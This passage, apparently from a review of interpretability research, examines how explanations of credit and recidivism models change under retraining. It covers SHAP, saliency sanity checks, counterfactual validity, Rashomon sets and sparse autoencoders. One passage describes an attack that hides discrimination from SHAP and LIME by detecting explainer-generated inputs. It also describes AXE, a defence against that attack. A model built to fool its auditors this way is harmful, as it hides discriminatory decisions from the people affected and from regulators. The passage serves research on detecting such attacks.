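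Hwang and colleagues attribute only part of the explainer's variation to the background records, because SHAP may also sample subsets of features, and the seed for that step had no effect in their software. The problem should be most serious for German credit, whose 16 features have 65,536 subsets, too many for the sampling budget to cover. The budget does cover all 1,024 subsets of ten features. When the researchers used every training record as background, the disagreement on the diabetes data practically vanished. On German credit, the top three features still changed in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the neural networks, presumably because of the sampled subsets. This uncontrolled noise would also be present when they varied the training seed, so some of the disagreement on German credit that looks like model change may be noise.

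A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. SHAP's explanations barely change between runs if it uses 100 typical profiles from k-means clustering instead of 100 randomly drawn real records. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, explanations using the profiles had different top three features from an explanation based on all the training records in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for randomly drawn records. This happens because the profiles slightly change what SHAP calculates.

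### Destroying the model to test the explainer

An explainer that gave every applicant the same list of features, whatever the model, would have no noise and be perfectly stable under retraining, but it would provide no information about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to detect such explainers and applied them to heatmaps for image classifiers.

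The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the network learned. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. Its heatmaps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

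The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values as they pass back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in an image without a trained model. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the correlation between the original and new signed attributions fell to zero almost immediately.

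Later work showed that an explainer can fail these tests even when its explanations depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only one object. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should use the digit too. They therefore built tasks in which the features a trained network should use differ from the most obvious ones in the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

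Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The first is that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random heatmaps have nothing in common and so appear highly sensitive to the model. The second is that randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should show the grass as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Randomising every layer removes the second objection but not the first.

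Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient on the randomisation test but much better on an occlusion test, which covers the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. They conclude that nobody should rank explainers by the randomisation test alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, similarly treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient.

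The idea has survived as a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead fish, recommends applying the explainer to B randomised networks as well as the trained one and scoring how well each explanation fits. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

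With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A low p-value shows that the explanation fits better than it would for a random network, but does not show that the explanation is correct.

Rerunning the explainer on the same model detects one that returns noise, because its answers change between runs. The randomisation test misses this fault, but it does detect a constant explainer, which gives the same answer on every rerun.

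### Small differences between good models

Randomising the weights changes a model far more than retraining does, so an explainer could easily distinguish a trained network from a randomised one and still miss or exaggerate the differences between two trained networks.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that an explanation should help a developer choose between models that predict equally well. If two models reach similar predictions in different ways, their explanations should differ, a requirement they call "model relativism". Some common scoring methods discourage this. Several scores compare only the order and signs of the attributions with those of a linear model's coefficients. A single explanation can therefore get full marks for both a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and one with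 0.5 and 0.3, even though the first relies relatively more on its first feature. Other scores compare every model's explanation with one fixed "correct" answer, such as the region of an image that contains the object, and so reward an explainer for producing explanations that don't show differences between models.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether differences between models' explanations correspond to differences in their behaviour. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the lowest, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. When SHAP named different top features for two models, they shifted each of those features by a fixed amount and checked whether each model was more sensitive to the feature SHAP had named for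 it.

Two models had different top features in only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons. The models' sensitivities did not match the explanations in 76 per cent of those cases for the housing data and 66 per cent for the wine data, which is close to what random attributions would produce. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations are often artefacts of the explainer.

But a correct explanation can fail this test. Suppose an applicant's first feature is 3 above average and her second is 1 above. A linear model with coefficients of 1 and 2.9 gives attributions of 3 and 2.9, so the first feature ranks first in SHAP. A nearly identical model with coefficients of 1.02 and 3.1 gives 3.06 and 3.1, so the second feature ranks first. Both sets of attributions are exact. But in both models, shifting the second feature changes the output about three times as much as shifting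 the first by the same amount, so the first model's explanation fails the test. SHAP measures the effect of moving a feature from its average to its actual value, while the test measures the effect of a fixed shift. The result is better evidence that a list of top features exaggerates small differences between models.

LIME showed the opposite pattern, naming different top features in 3 per cent of comparisons for the houses and under 1 per cent for the wines. One feature may dominate in every model, or LIME's simple local approximation may smooth out the differences. Spieker and colleagues do not settle which, so LIME's greater stability here does not yet count in its favour.

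### Advice that can be checked

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, such as "with 3,000 more income you would have been accepted". Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by entering the higher income. If the model accepts the altered application, the explanation is right about that model. If a retrained model refuses the same altered application, the difference comes from the change in the model, not from an explainer error.

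Suppose the lender accepts incomes of 40,000 or more, and an applicant earns 37,000. The advice to earn 3,000 more is correct. If retraining moves the cut-off to 40,500, she can follow the advice exactly and still be refused. Many methods search for the smallest change that works, so their advice puts the applicant only just past the cut-off. If retraining is equally likely to move the cut-off up or down, about half of such advice will fail.

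In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by generating counterfactuals from one neural network and testing them on 100 others. The others were trained either with a new random seed or with the same starting weights but one randomly chosen record missing from the training data. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that failed on three credit datasets.

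| Method | German, record removed | German, new seed | Home equity, record removed | Home equity, new seed | Taiwan, record removed | Taiwan, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 36 | 56 | 55 | 61 | 27 | 72 |
| Change that resembles real data | 20 | 35 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| Smallest change, then stable search | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing a single record from the dataset invalidated between 27 and 55 per cent of the smallest-change advice. The highest rate in the study was 94 per cent, on data about epileptic seizures, for a method from research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network). A moving boundary alone would not produce a rate so far above half. Its advice probably depended on quirks of the first network that the others did not share.

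The stable search in the last row starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes gradually. It does this by maximising the average score along a straight line from an all-zero input to the new point. The resulting advice survives retraining much better but requires larger changes from the applicant. The average distance between the original application and the suggested one rose from 0.11 to 1.71 on the home-equity data and from 4.49 to 6.23 on German credit.

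Asking for a bigger change does not work as well. In a linear model, moving further past the boundary always makes a decision safer. But a deep network has many boundaries, and moving away from one can bring the applicant closer to another. Black and colleagues found that the size of the change explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in failure rates on any dataset, and usually about 5 per cent or less.

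### Deleted records

European privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted, which may require a lender to retrain its model. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) searched for the few records whose removal would invalidate the most advice to other people. They tested linear models and a mathematical approximation of very wide neural networks on data about law students' grades and home-equity loans.

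For the linear models, removing as few as five well-chosen records invalidated up to 95 per cent of the advice. The paper's abstract gives the number as two, but its main results report five. The neural approximation needed about nine removals for a similar effect. Removing records at random always had much less effect, so a lender should not expect a typical removal request to invalidate this much advice.

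For linear regression, a formula shows which records matter. Removing record i changes the coefficients by

(XᵀX)⁻¹xi · ri / (1 − hi),

where X contains all the training inputs, ri is the model's error on record i, and hi, known as leverage, measures how unusual the record's inputs are. A record has a large effect if the model fits it badly and its inputs are unusual. Raising hi from 0 to 0.5 doubles the last factor, for the same error.

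A small change in the model could produce a failure rate of 95 per cent. Pawelczyk and colleagues directed all the advice towards the same target, the median score, and counted a case as a failure if the new score fell below that target. A small drop in everyone's score could therefore invalidate most of the advice, just as a cut-off of 40,001 would exclude everyone the lender had told to reach exactly 40,000.

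In the networks that Black and colleagues studied, by contrast, removing one random record was often enough. The difference is plausible because linear regression has a single best solution that one ordinary record can barely move, whereas a small change early in a deep network's training can lead to a different solution.

Leaving the most influential records out of the training data from the start reduced failures by up to 6 percentage points in initial tests. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023) proposes a method for generating advice that survives deletions. It notes that advice designed to withstand random noise in the model's parameters is not guaranteed to survive a deletion, because the change a deletion makes to the parameters is not random.

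### Disagreement on inputs that never occur

Retraining can invalidate advice even when the old and new models give every real applicant the same score. Suppose a lender requires a score of 8, and an applicant's income is 3 on both the form (x1) and the tax record (x2). The model 2·x1 gives her a 6, so the smallest change that would get her approved is to raise the income on the form to 4 and leave the tax record at 3. But if retraining produces the model 2·x2, the changed application still scores 6 and fails.

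Advice to raise both incomes to 4 would have worked for both models, because they agree on every applicant whose incomes match. The failed advice described an applicant with unequal incomes. This difference may partly explain why changes resembling real data survived better in the experiments of Black and colleagues.

SHAP attributions can differ for the same reason. Suppose an applicant has two incomes, both equal to 3, and the background data contains a person whose two incomes both equal 1. The table shows the inputs that interventional SHAP builds from their records.

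| Revealed features | Form, tax record | Output of 2·x1 | Output of 2·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Form only | 3, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Tax record only | 1, 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 3, 3 | 6 | 6 |

The models agree on the two realistic inputs and disagree on the two artificial ones. That disagreement is the only reason the attributions are 4 and 0 for one model and 0 and 4 for the other. With ten features, SHAP uses up to 1,024 subsets for each background record, and all but two mix the records of two people. Many of the mixtures may be plausible, but others will describe someone like a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

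Each explanation describes its model accurately, but both depend on outputs that the training data did not determine and that may be accidents of the random seed. Blaming the explainer is therefore slightly misleading here, and so is blaming the models, since the two models agree on all realistic applicants.

An attacker can also create such a difference deliberately. In 2019, Dylan Slack and colleagues described an attack that hides discrimination from SHAP and LIME. The model's output depends on race or gender when the input is realistic, but on a harmless feature when the input looks like one an explainer generated. The explanation then attributes the decisions to the harmless feature, although every real person gets a decision based on race or gender.

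*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced AXE, a method that scores an explanation without using artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues tested it against ten versions of this attack, on one credit and two criminal-justice datasets. For each person, AXE takes the features the explanation ranks highest, finds the real people most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. If the model decides by gender, for example, gender should predict its decisions much better than the harmless feature does.

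AXE gave the true explanation a higher score than the false one in all ten cases. For a German credit model designed to fool SHAP, the scores were 0.99 and 0.69. Two older scores, which alter the features and measure how the output changes, were wrong in three and seven of the ten cases. Like the explainers, they rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, so the attack can distort them too.

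The test suited AXE because each model used a single feature for all its real decisions. AXE would not help with the lender's two incomes, because the form and the tax record predict the decisions equally well. An explanation naming either would get the same score for both models. AXE uses only a model's decisions on real records, so a given explanation gets the same score for any two models that make the same decisions on those records, even if they work differently.

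Two of the principles that Rawal and colleagues propose conflict here. Model relativism requires different explanations for models that work differently, which applies to 2·x1 and 2·x2 because they use different columns. On-manifold evaluation requires an explanation to depend only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs, so both models should get the same explanation. Which principle should take priority depends on whether mismatched incomes could ever reach the lender.

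A direct test is to compare how often two models disagree on real records with how often they disagree on the artificial inputs that the explainer queries. A much higher rate on the artificial inputs would suggest that the difference in explanations comes mostly from those inputs. Hwang and colleagues note that checking only the original case is not enough, because two models can give the same output for a person but different outputs when some of her features are hidden.

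Another option is observational SHAP, which tries to fill in only plausible values. If the explanations then agree, unrealistic inputs probably caused the disagreement. But observational SHAP is also noisy. When Hwang and colleagues reran it on fixed models for the diabetes data, the top feature differed in 5 to 6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for ordinary SHAP.

### What each test can rule out

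The result of any test that uses a faithfulness score also depends on which score is chosen. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much the output changes when only the features named in the explanation are kept, so a smaller change is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when those features are removed, so a larger change is better.

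Suppose a model gives 1 point if either of two incomes is high and 0.5 points for owning a home, and an applicant qualifies on all three. Keeping only the first income leaves a score of 1, and keeping only the home leaves 0.5, so sufficiency favours an explanation that names the first income. Removing the first income changes nothing, because the model still gives the point for the second. Removing the home lowers the score by 0.5, so comprehensiveness favours an explanation that names the home.

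The tests below are most useful in combination, since each one excludes a particular cause and leaves others open.

| Test and result | Cause it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the explainer on the same model gives the same explanation | Explainer noise | A consistent error in the explainer |
| Retraining changes the explanation although all the explainer's random samples are the same | Explainer noise as the source of the change | A real change in the model, an exaggerated one, or one limited to artificial inputs |
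| Randomising the weights changes the explanation | An explainer that ignores the model | Noise, or errors about the differences between good models |
| Each model responds more strongly to the feature named for it | A change of top feature with no basis in the models' behaviour | A difference too small to matter |
| The model accepts the application that a counterfactual recommends | Explainer error about whether that change works | Failure under the next model |
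| Two models disagree as often on real records as on the explainer's artificial inputs | A difference limited to artificial inputs | An explainer that exaggerates the difference |

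## Studies of whole sets of near-optimal models

Retraining reveals only the models that a particular training procedure reaches. With a squared penalty, for example, retraining would never give the lender 2·x1 or 2·x2, although both fit its records as well as x1 + x2 does. Some researchers therefore study the whole Rashomon set, including the good models that training would not find.

The idea goes back to Breiman (2001), who pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and that many of these subsets usually predict almost as well as the best. In his three example equations, only one variable appeared more than once. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three features, changing only the starting weights, and found 32 different solutions with about the same test error.

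Breiman argued that training is unstable when many different models have nearly the same error, because a slight change in the data can change which one training produces.

### Model reliance and its range

Fisher and colleagues turned Breiman's idea into a measurement. Their model reliance compares a model's error before and after someone shuffles one feature among the people in the data:

model reliance = error after shuffling / original error.

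If shuffling a feature's values raises a model's error from 0.10 to 0.25, the model's reliance on that feature is 2.5. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance across the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is high, every model in the set relies heavily on the feature, and if the highest value is close to 1, none of them relies on it much.

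The ratio is defined only if the original error is above zero, so suppose the outcome in the lender's data is twice the income plus random noise, and that the noise and the incomes each have a variance of 1. The model a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 then has a reliance on x1 of 1 + 2a², which is 1 for 2·x2, 3 for x1 + x2 and 9 for 2·x1. Retraining with a squared penalty would give a reliance of about 3 every time, while the reliance ranges from 1 to 9 across all the models with no negative weights.

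Fisher and colleagues applied the measure to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Outsiders cannot inspect COMPAS, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. The researchers trained models to predict these scores rather than reoffending, and considered every model in a flexible class whose error was at most about 10 per cent above a reference model's.

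| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over the set | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models ignore race and sex, and shuffling those two variables raises no good model's error by more than 56 per cent. This range does not overlap with the range for age, prior offences and the charge, so every good model relies more on those three variables than on race and sex, a conclusion that studying a single model could not have supported.

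Applying the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations where the true relationship was curved but all the candidate models were linear. Under moderate curvature, their ranges still covered the true reliance when ordinary bootstrap intervals had begun to fail, but the ranges were two to four times as wide as those intervals. Under strong curvature, both methods failed, and more data generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

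Shuffling also creates unrealistic people, such as applicants whose two incomes differ. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among people who match on the other features. Applicants with the same tax record also have the same income on the form, so shuffling the form changes nothing and every model in the lender's family gets a reliance of 1. Reliance no longer differs between models, but each income now looks useless, even though income largely determines the outcome, because the conditional version measures only what one feature adds to the others.

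### Variable importance clouds

A separate range for each feature doesn't show how the values combine. In the lender's example, reliance on either income can be as low as 1, but no good model has a reliance of 1 on both. The possible pairs include 1 and 9, 3 and 3, and 9 and 1. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) proposed preserving these combinations in a cloud with one point for each good model, whose coordinates are the model's reliance on each feature.

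They computed the cloud for logistic regression models that predicted whether 7,214 defendants in Broward County would reoffend within two years. Reliance on race ranged from 1 to about 1.05, and reliance on prior criminal history reached about 1.13. The models that relied most on race had a reliance on criminal history of only 1.025 to 1.075, and those that relied most on criminal history relied less on race. The trade-off was slight, but decision trees showed a similar pattern.

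Dong and Rudin use this to criticise an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. They say ProPublica found a linear model of the COMPAS scores that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. They object that another equally good model might not use race. The objection is sound, but the models in their own experiment predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score, so the experiment does not test ProPublica's conclusion. The study by Fisher and colleagues comes closer to testing it, because its models predict the score.

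### Listing every good tree

A computer can list the entire Rashomon set for some kinds of model. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this for small decision trees, which sort cases using a short series of yes-or-no questions. Their program, TreeFARMS, scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction.

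The program builds trees piece by piece and assumes that the unfinished part of each tree will make as few errors as possible. If even this best case exceeds the limit for the set, the program discards every completion of that tree, which never removes a tree that belongs to the set. Suppose the limit is 0.22 and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. An unfinished tree with five leaves that already misclassifies 18 per cent of the records has a score of at least 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23, so no completion of it can belong to the set.

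On the small benchmark Monk2, with a margin of 10 per cent, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. Xin and colleagues also tried four ways of sampling trees, most of which fitted trees to many random subsets of the data. One produced only 488 distinct trees and the others about 20,000, and most of the sampled trees were not good enough to belong to the set of good trees.

The comparison exaggerates how much variety the samples missed, since many of the 100 million trees may make the same splits in a different order. But model class reliance depends on the trees that rely on a variable most and least, which a sample can easily leave out. The range from a sample of good models therefore can't be wider than the true range and may be narrower.

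Xin and colleagues used the full list to calculate how much every tree relied on each feature. In survey data on whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, two features that recorded how often a person went to bars were the most important in every good tree. In data on criminal defendants, features that counted prior offences were very important to some good trees but less important to others.

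These results help show whether an unstable explanation is the explainer's fault. People can read a small tree directly, and the calculation covers all the near-optimal trees. If reliance on a feature still varies widely among them, the cause is underspecification. The data and the choice of model class allow several different trees, so a better explainer could not narrow the range.

Marx and colleagues fitted two linear classifiers to the same records of defendants. Both had a training error of 32.7 per cent and a test error of 33.4 per cent, and they made almost the same predictions. But being 25 or younger added 0.5 points to the risk score in one model and 10.3 in the other, so large differences between weights do not always mean large differences in decisions.

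An exact range still does not show how often retraining would change an explanation. The result also does not carry over to SHAP explanations of neural networks, where both the models and the explainer could contribute to differences between explanations.

Xin and colleagues did prove a result about removing training records. If someone removes K of n records, the best tree for the remaining data was already in the original set, provided that the margin, as a fraction of the best score, is at least

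2K / (n × best score).

With 10,000 records and a best score of 0.2, the list must include every tree within 2 per cent of that score to allow for the removal of 20 records. The best tree may change, but the new one will already be on the list. A lender with this list could therefore see in advance which explanations a small deletion might produce.

### Approximations and samples

Exact search becomes impractical for larger problems because its time and memory grow exponentially with tree depth and the number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 possible trees of depth 4. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method. To evaluate a possible split on a feature, PRAXIS quickly completes the tree with a good but imperfect method, and it discards the split if the completed tree exceeds the limit.

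TreeFARMS discards a branch only when even its best case is too poor. PRAXIS can lose good trees because it may discard a branch when its quick method fails to find a good completion that exists. Heile and colleagues report that PRAXIS regularly recovers almost the full set while using orders of magnitude less time and memory than exact methods. It also recovers far more of the set than repeated training on random resamples.

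*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, which lists the trees from best to worst, so a user who stops early still has a complete Rashomon set with a smaller margin.

Nobody can list every good neural network for a realistic task, so researchers sample them by retraining, altering a trained network's weights, or using dropout. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses dropout at prediction time to turn one trained network into many similar ones, most of which should predict about equally well. This takes much less computation than training each network separately. But all the variants share the same trained weights, so the sample probably misses networks that solve the task very differently.

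If such a sample contains conflicting explanations, good models can disagree. If it contains none, the search may simply have been too narrow.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

Scientists usually care more about the process behind the data than about any one model. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models fit equally well, statisticians cannot determine which one generated the data. Listing all the good models helps, but the list depends on the sample.

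*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows how large this effect can be. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues sampled with replacement from 124 simulated records to make 500 datasets. The number of good trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across these datasets. They measured importance as a difference, so zero means no importance. One feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees in one dataset, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that good models can do without the feature, while the second suggests that they all need it.

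Their method combines both kinds of variation:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original records, with replacement.
2. Find the whole Rashomon set for the new dataset.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in every model in that set, and record the share of models at or below each level of importance.
4. Repeat this many times and average the shares.

The method produces a distribution of importance. Suppose one resample has four good models, three of which use a feature, and another has 100 good models, 50 of which use it. The method averages 75 and 50 per cent to get 62.5 per cent. Pooling all 104 models would give 51 per cent, because most of them come from the second resample.

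Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated processes with known relevant features. It separated relevant from irrelevant features without error, but so did four of the other methods. In a harder test, they checked whether an interval calculated from one dataset would contain the feature's true importance in 500 new datasets. The method's intervals did so 95 per cent of the time, while each of the four alternatives failed almost completely for at least one feature. The method's intervals were also more repeatable. For processes with noise, intervals from separate datasets had a median overlap of 0.69 (1 means identical), compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and for variable importance clouds.

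These are good results, but the simulated features were essentially independent, so the tests left out the correlated features that cause much of the trouble. The theory behind the method has the same gap. Donnelly and colleagues connect the distribution to the true process by assuming that models close to the truth in loss are also close to it in importance. The lender's two incomes violate this assumption, since the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 have the same loss but opposite importance. For such data, the method would give a repeatable description of the uncertainty without showing which income matters.

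Donnelly and colleagues also applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells to find genes associated with high levels of the virus's RNA. They used 738 resamples, which by their formula, ln(2/δ)/(2t²), is enough to estimate a share to within t = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4 per cent of good trees on average.

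They describe this as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, but in 96.2 per cent of the resamples the range of importance included zero, so there were usually good trees that did not need the gene. It is still sensible to study the gene in the laboratory, because good models often use it. But the cells came from only two donors, and resampling them cannot show how much the result would vary between people.

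### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Researchers can also use the whole set to count the people for whom a decision depends on which near-optimal model a lender or court uses. Marx and colleagues define two measures that compare competing models with a baseline, such as the model in use. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share who would get a different prediction if a single competing model replaced the baseline.

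Suppose the Rashomon set contains three models, each of which is wrong about two of five past applicants.

| Applicant | Outcome | Baseline | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaid | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| B | Defaulted | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| C | Repaid | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| D | Repaid | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| E | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

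Model 1 changes the decisions for A and B, and model 2 changes those for C and D. Four of the five decisions change under at least one of the models, so the ambiguity is 80 per cent. Replacing the baseline with either model changes two decisions, so the discrepancy is 40 per cent.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for linear classifiers on eight datasets about reoffending and failure to appear in court. To find the ambiguity, they took each person in turn, searched for the most accurate classifier that reversed that person's prediction, and checked whether its error was within the margin. With a margin of one percentage point, the ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

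In data on 5,380 defendants scored by COMPAS, the ambiguity was 44 per cent and the discrepancy 17 per cent. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 logistic regression models with different penalties, they found only 10 per cent ambiguity and 7 per cent discrepancy. Even this large sample missed most of the conflicts, because all the models came from one training method. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) and similar studies of neural networks have to rely on samples of this kind. *Rashomon Capacity* used 100 models because searching the whole set was infeasible.

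But ambiguity describes the worst case. It counts a person even if only one good model in a million would change the prediction, and it doesn't measure how likely a developer is to choose that model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives a practical interpretation of ambiguity as the share of cases a lender would have to leave undecided if it decided only those on which all good models agreed.

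The number of good models is as poor a guide to conflicting predictions as it was to conflicting explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varying the starting weights often produced fewer good models but more conflicting predictions. Ambiguity and discrepancy also cannot replace a measure of how stable explanations are, because they were only weakly related to that stability in the retraining experiments.

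### Choosing the margin

All these results depend on the margin. A wide margin creates multiplicity by including models that are clearly worse than the best, while a narrow one excludes models that might do better on new data and so understates multiplicity.

Studies also define margins differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Marx and colleagues allowed one extra percentage point of error, which is a relative increase of about 3 per cent for a baseline error of 32.7 per cent. A relative margin of 10 per cent, similar to the one Fisher and colleagues used for a different loss, would allow 3.3 extra points on the same baseline.

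Marx and colleagues recommend a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use. Suppose a lender tests two models on 2,000 new records and they disagree on 10 per cent of them. The difference between their error rates has a standard error of about √(0.10/2,000), or 0.7 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. With 200,000 records, that threshold falls to about 0.14 points. A margin of one point would be reasonable for the smaller test but would include clearly worse models in the larger one.

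A lender might also choose a wider margin because it would accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for some other benefit. The set then contains the models the lender is willing to use, including some it knows are less accurate. If the explanations of two of these models conflict, the conflict may disappear when the lender considers only the most accurate models, so it is weaker evidence that the data don't determine the explanation. Marx and colleagues suggest plotting ambiguity and discrepancy for every possible margin, which at least shows readers how much a result depends on the margin.

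### Arbitrary decisions or a choice of models

Marx and colleagues regard multiplicity mainly as a problem for the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model. They argue that these people should have a say in the choice and be able to contest the result. A court or lender could also give them the more favourable prediction, or decide not to use the model. Multiplicity can affect some groups more than others. In one dataset on violent reoffending, near-optimal models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants.

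Xin and colleagues see an opportunity in having many good models. They propose that software should return all of them and let people choose one that is fairer, easier to use or more consistent with what experts know. In a study of coffee-shop coupons, Dong and Rudin doubted the answers to a survey question that asked people to imagine whether they had somewhere urgent to go, so they looked for the good model that relied least on it. That model's reliance on the question was 1.06, compared with 1.10 for the most accurate model, and its loss was about 3 per cent higher.

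Both views can be right about the same set of models, because the lender chooses the model and the applicant is subject to its decisions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) covers both concerns and describes methods that search the set for less discriminatory models. Giving a reason for choosing a model makes the choice less arbitrary, but it may not narrow the set to one. When Marx and colleagues selected the COMPAS models with the smallest difference in accuracy between racial groups, 102 competing models remained within 1 per cent of the best on that criterion.

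The same freedom lets a lender choose a model because of the explanations it produces. If applicants would object less to a refusal based on their tax records than to one based on the application form, the lender could deploy 2·x2 instead of 2·x1. The explanations would be faithful and would stay the same as long as the lender kept that model, but applicants would not learn from them that an equally accurate model would have produced a different reason.

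## Features and circuits inside neural networks across training runs

Feature attributions describe how a model's output depends on its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe the computation inside a neural network, including what its internal activity represents and which parts carry out a given task. Anyone can tell the lender's models 2·x1 and 2·x2 apart by reading their coefficients, and these researchers hope to learn something comparable about large networks.

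Their explanations can be unstable too, but the evidence comes from three kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The random seed of a network trained to explain the model | The model | Does the explainer find the same features again? |
| The prompts used in the analysis | The model | Do new prompts lead to the same circuit? |
| The seed or settings of the model's own training | The task | Do the two models solve the task in the same way? |

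A change counts as a training perturbation only if the model itself is retrained. The most popular explainer in this field is also a neural network with its own seed, so a headline about "different seeds" may refer to explainers trained with different seeds on the same model. In that case, any difference between the explanations is noise from the explainer.

### Matching features across sparse autoencoders

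A language model's activity at one layer is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the same neuron often responds in unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives every feature an activation and, in the common TopK design, sets all but the k largest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction (a list as long as the original) and adds the results. Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original list. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

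In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, and they differed only in the seed for their starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so features from two dictionaries must be paired before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.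 That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is much closer than random directions, since these are almost perpendicular in hundreds of dimensions.

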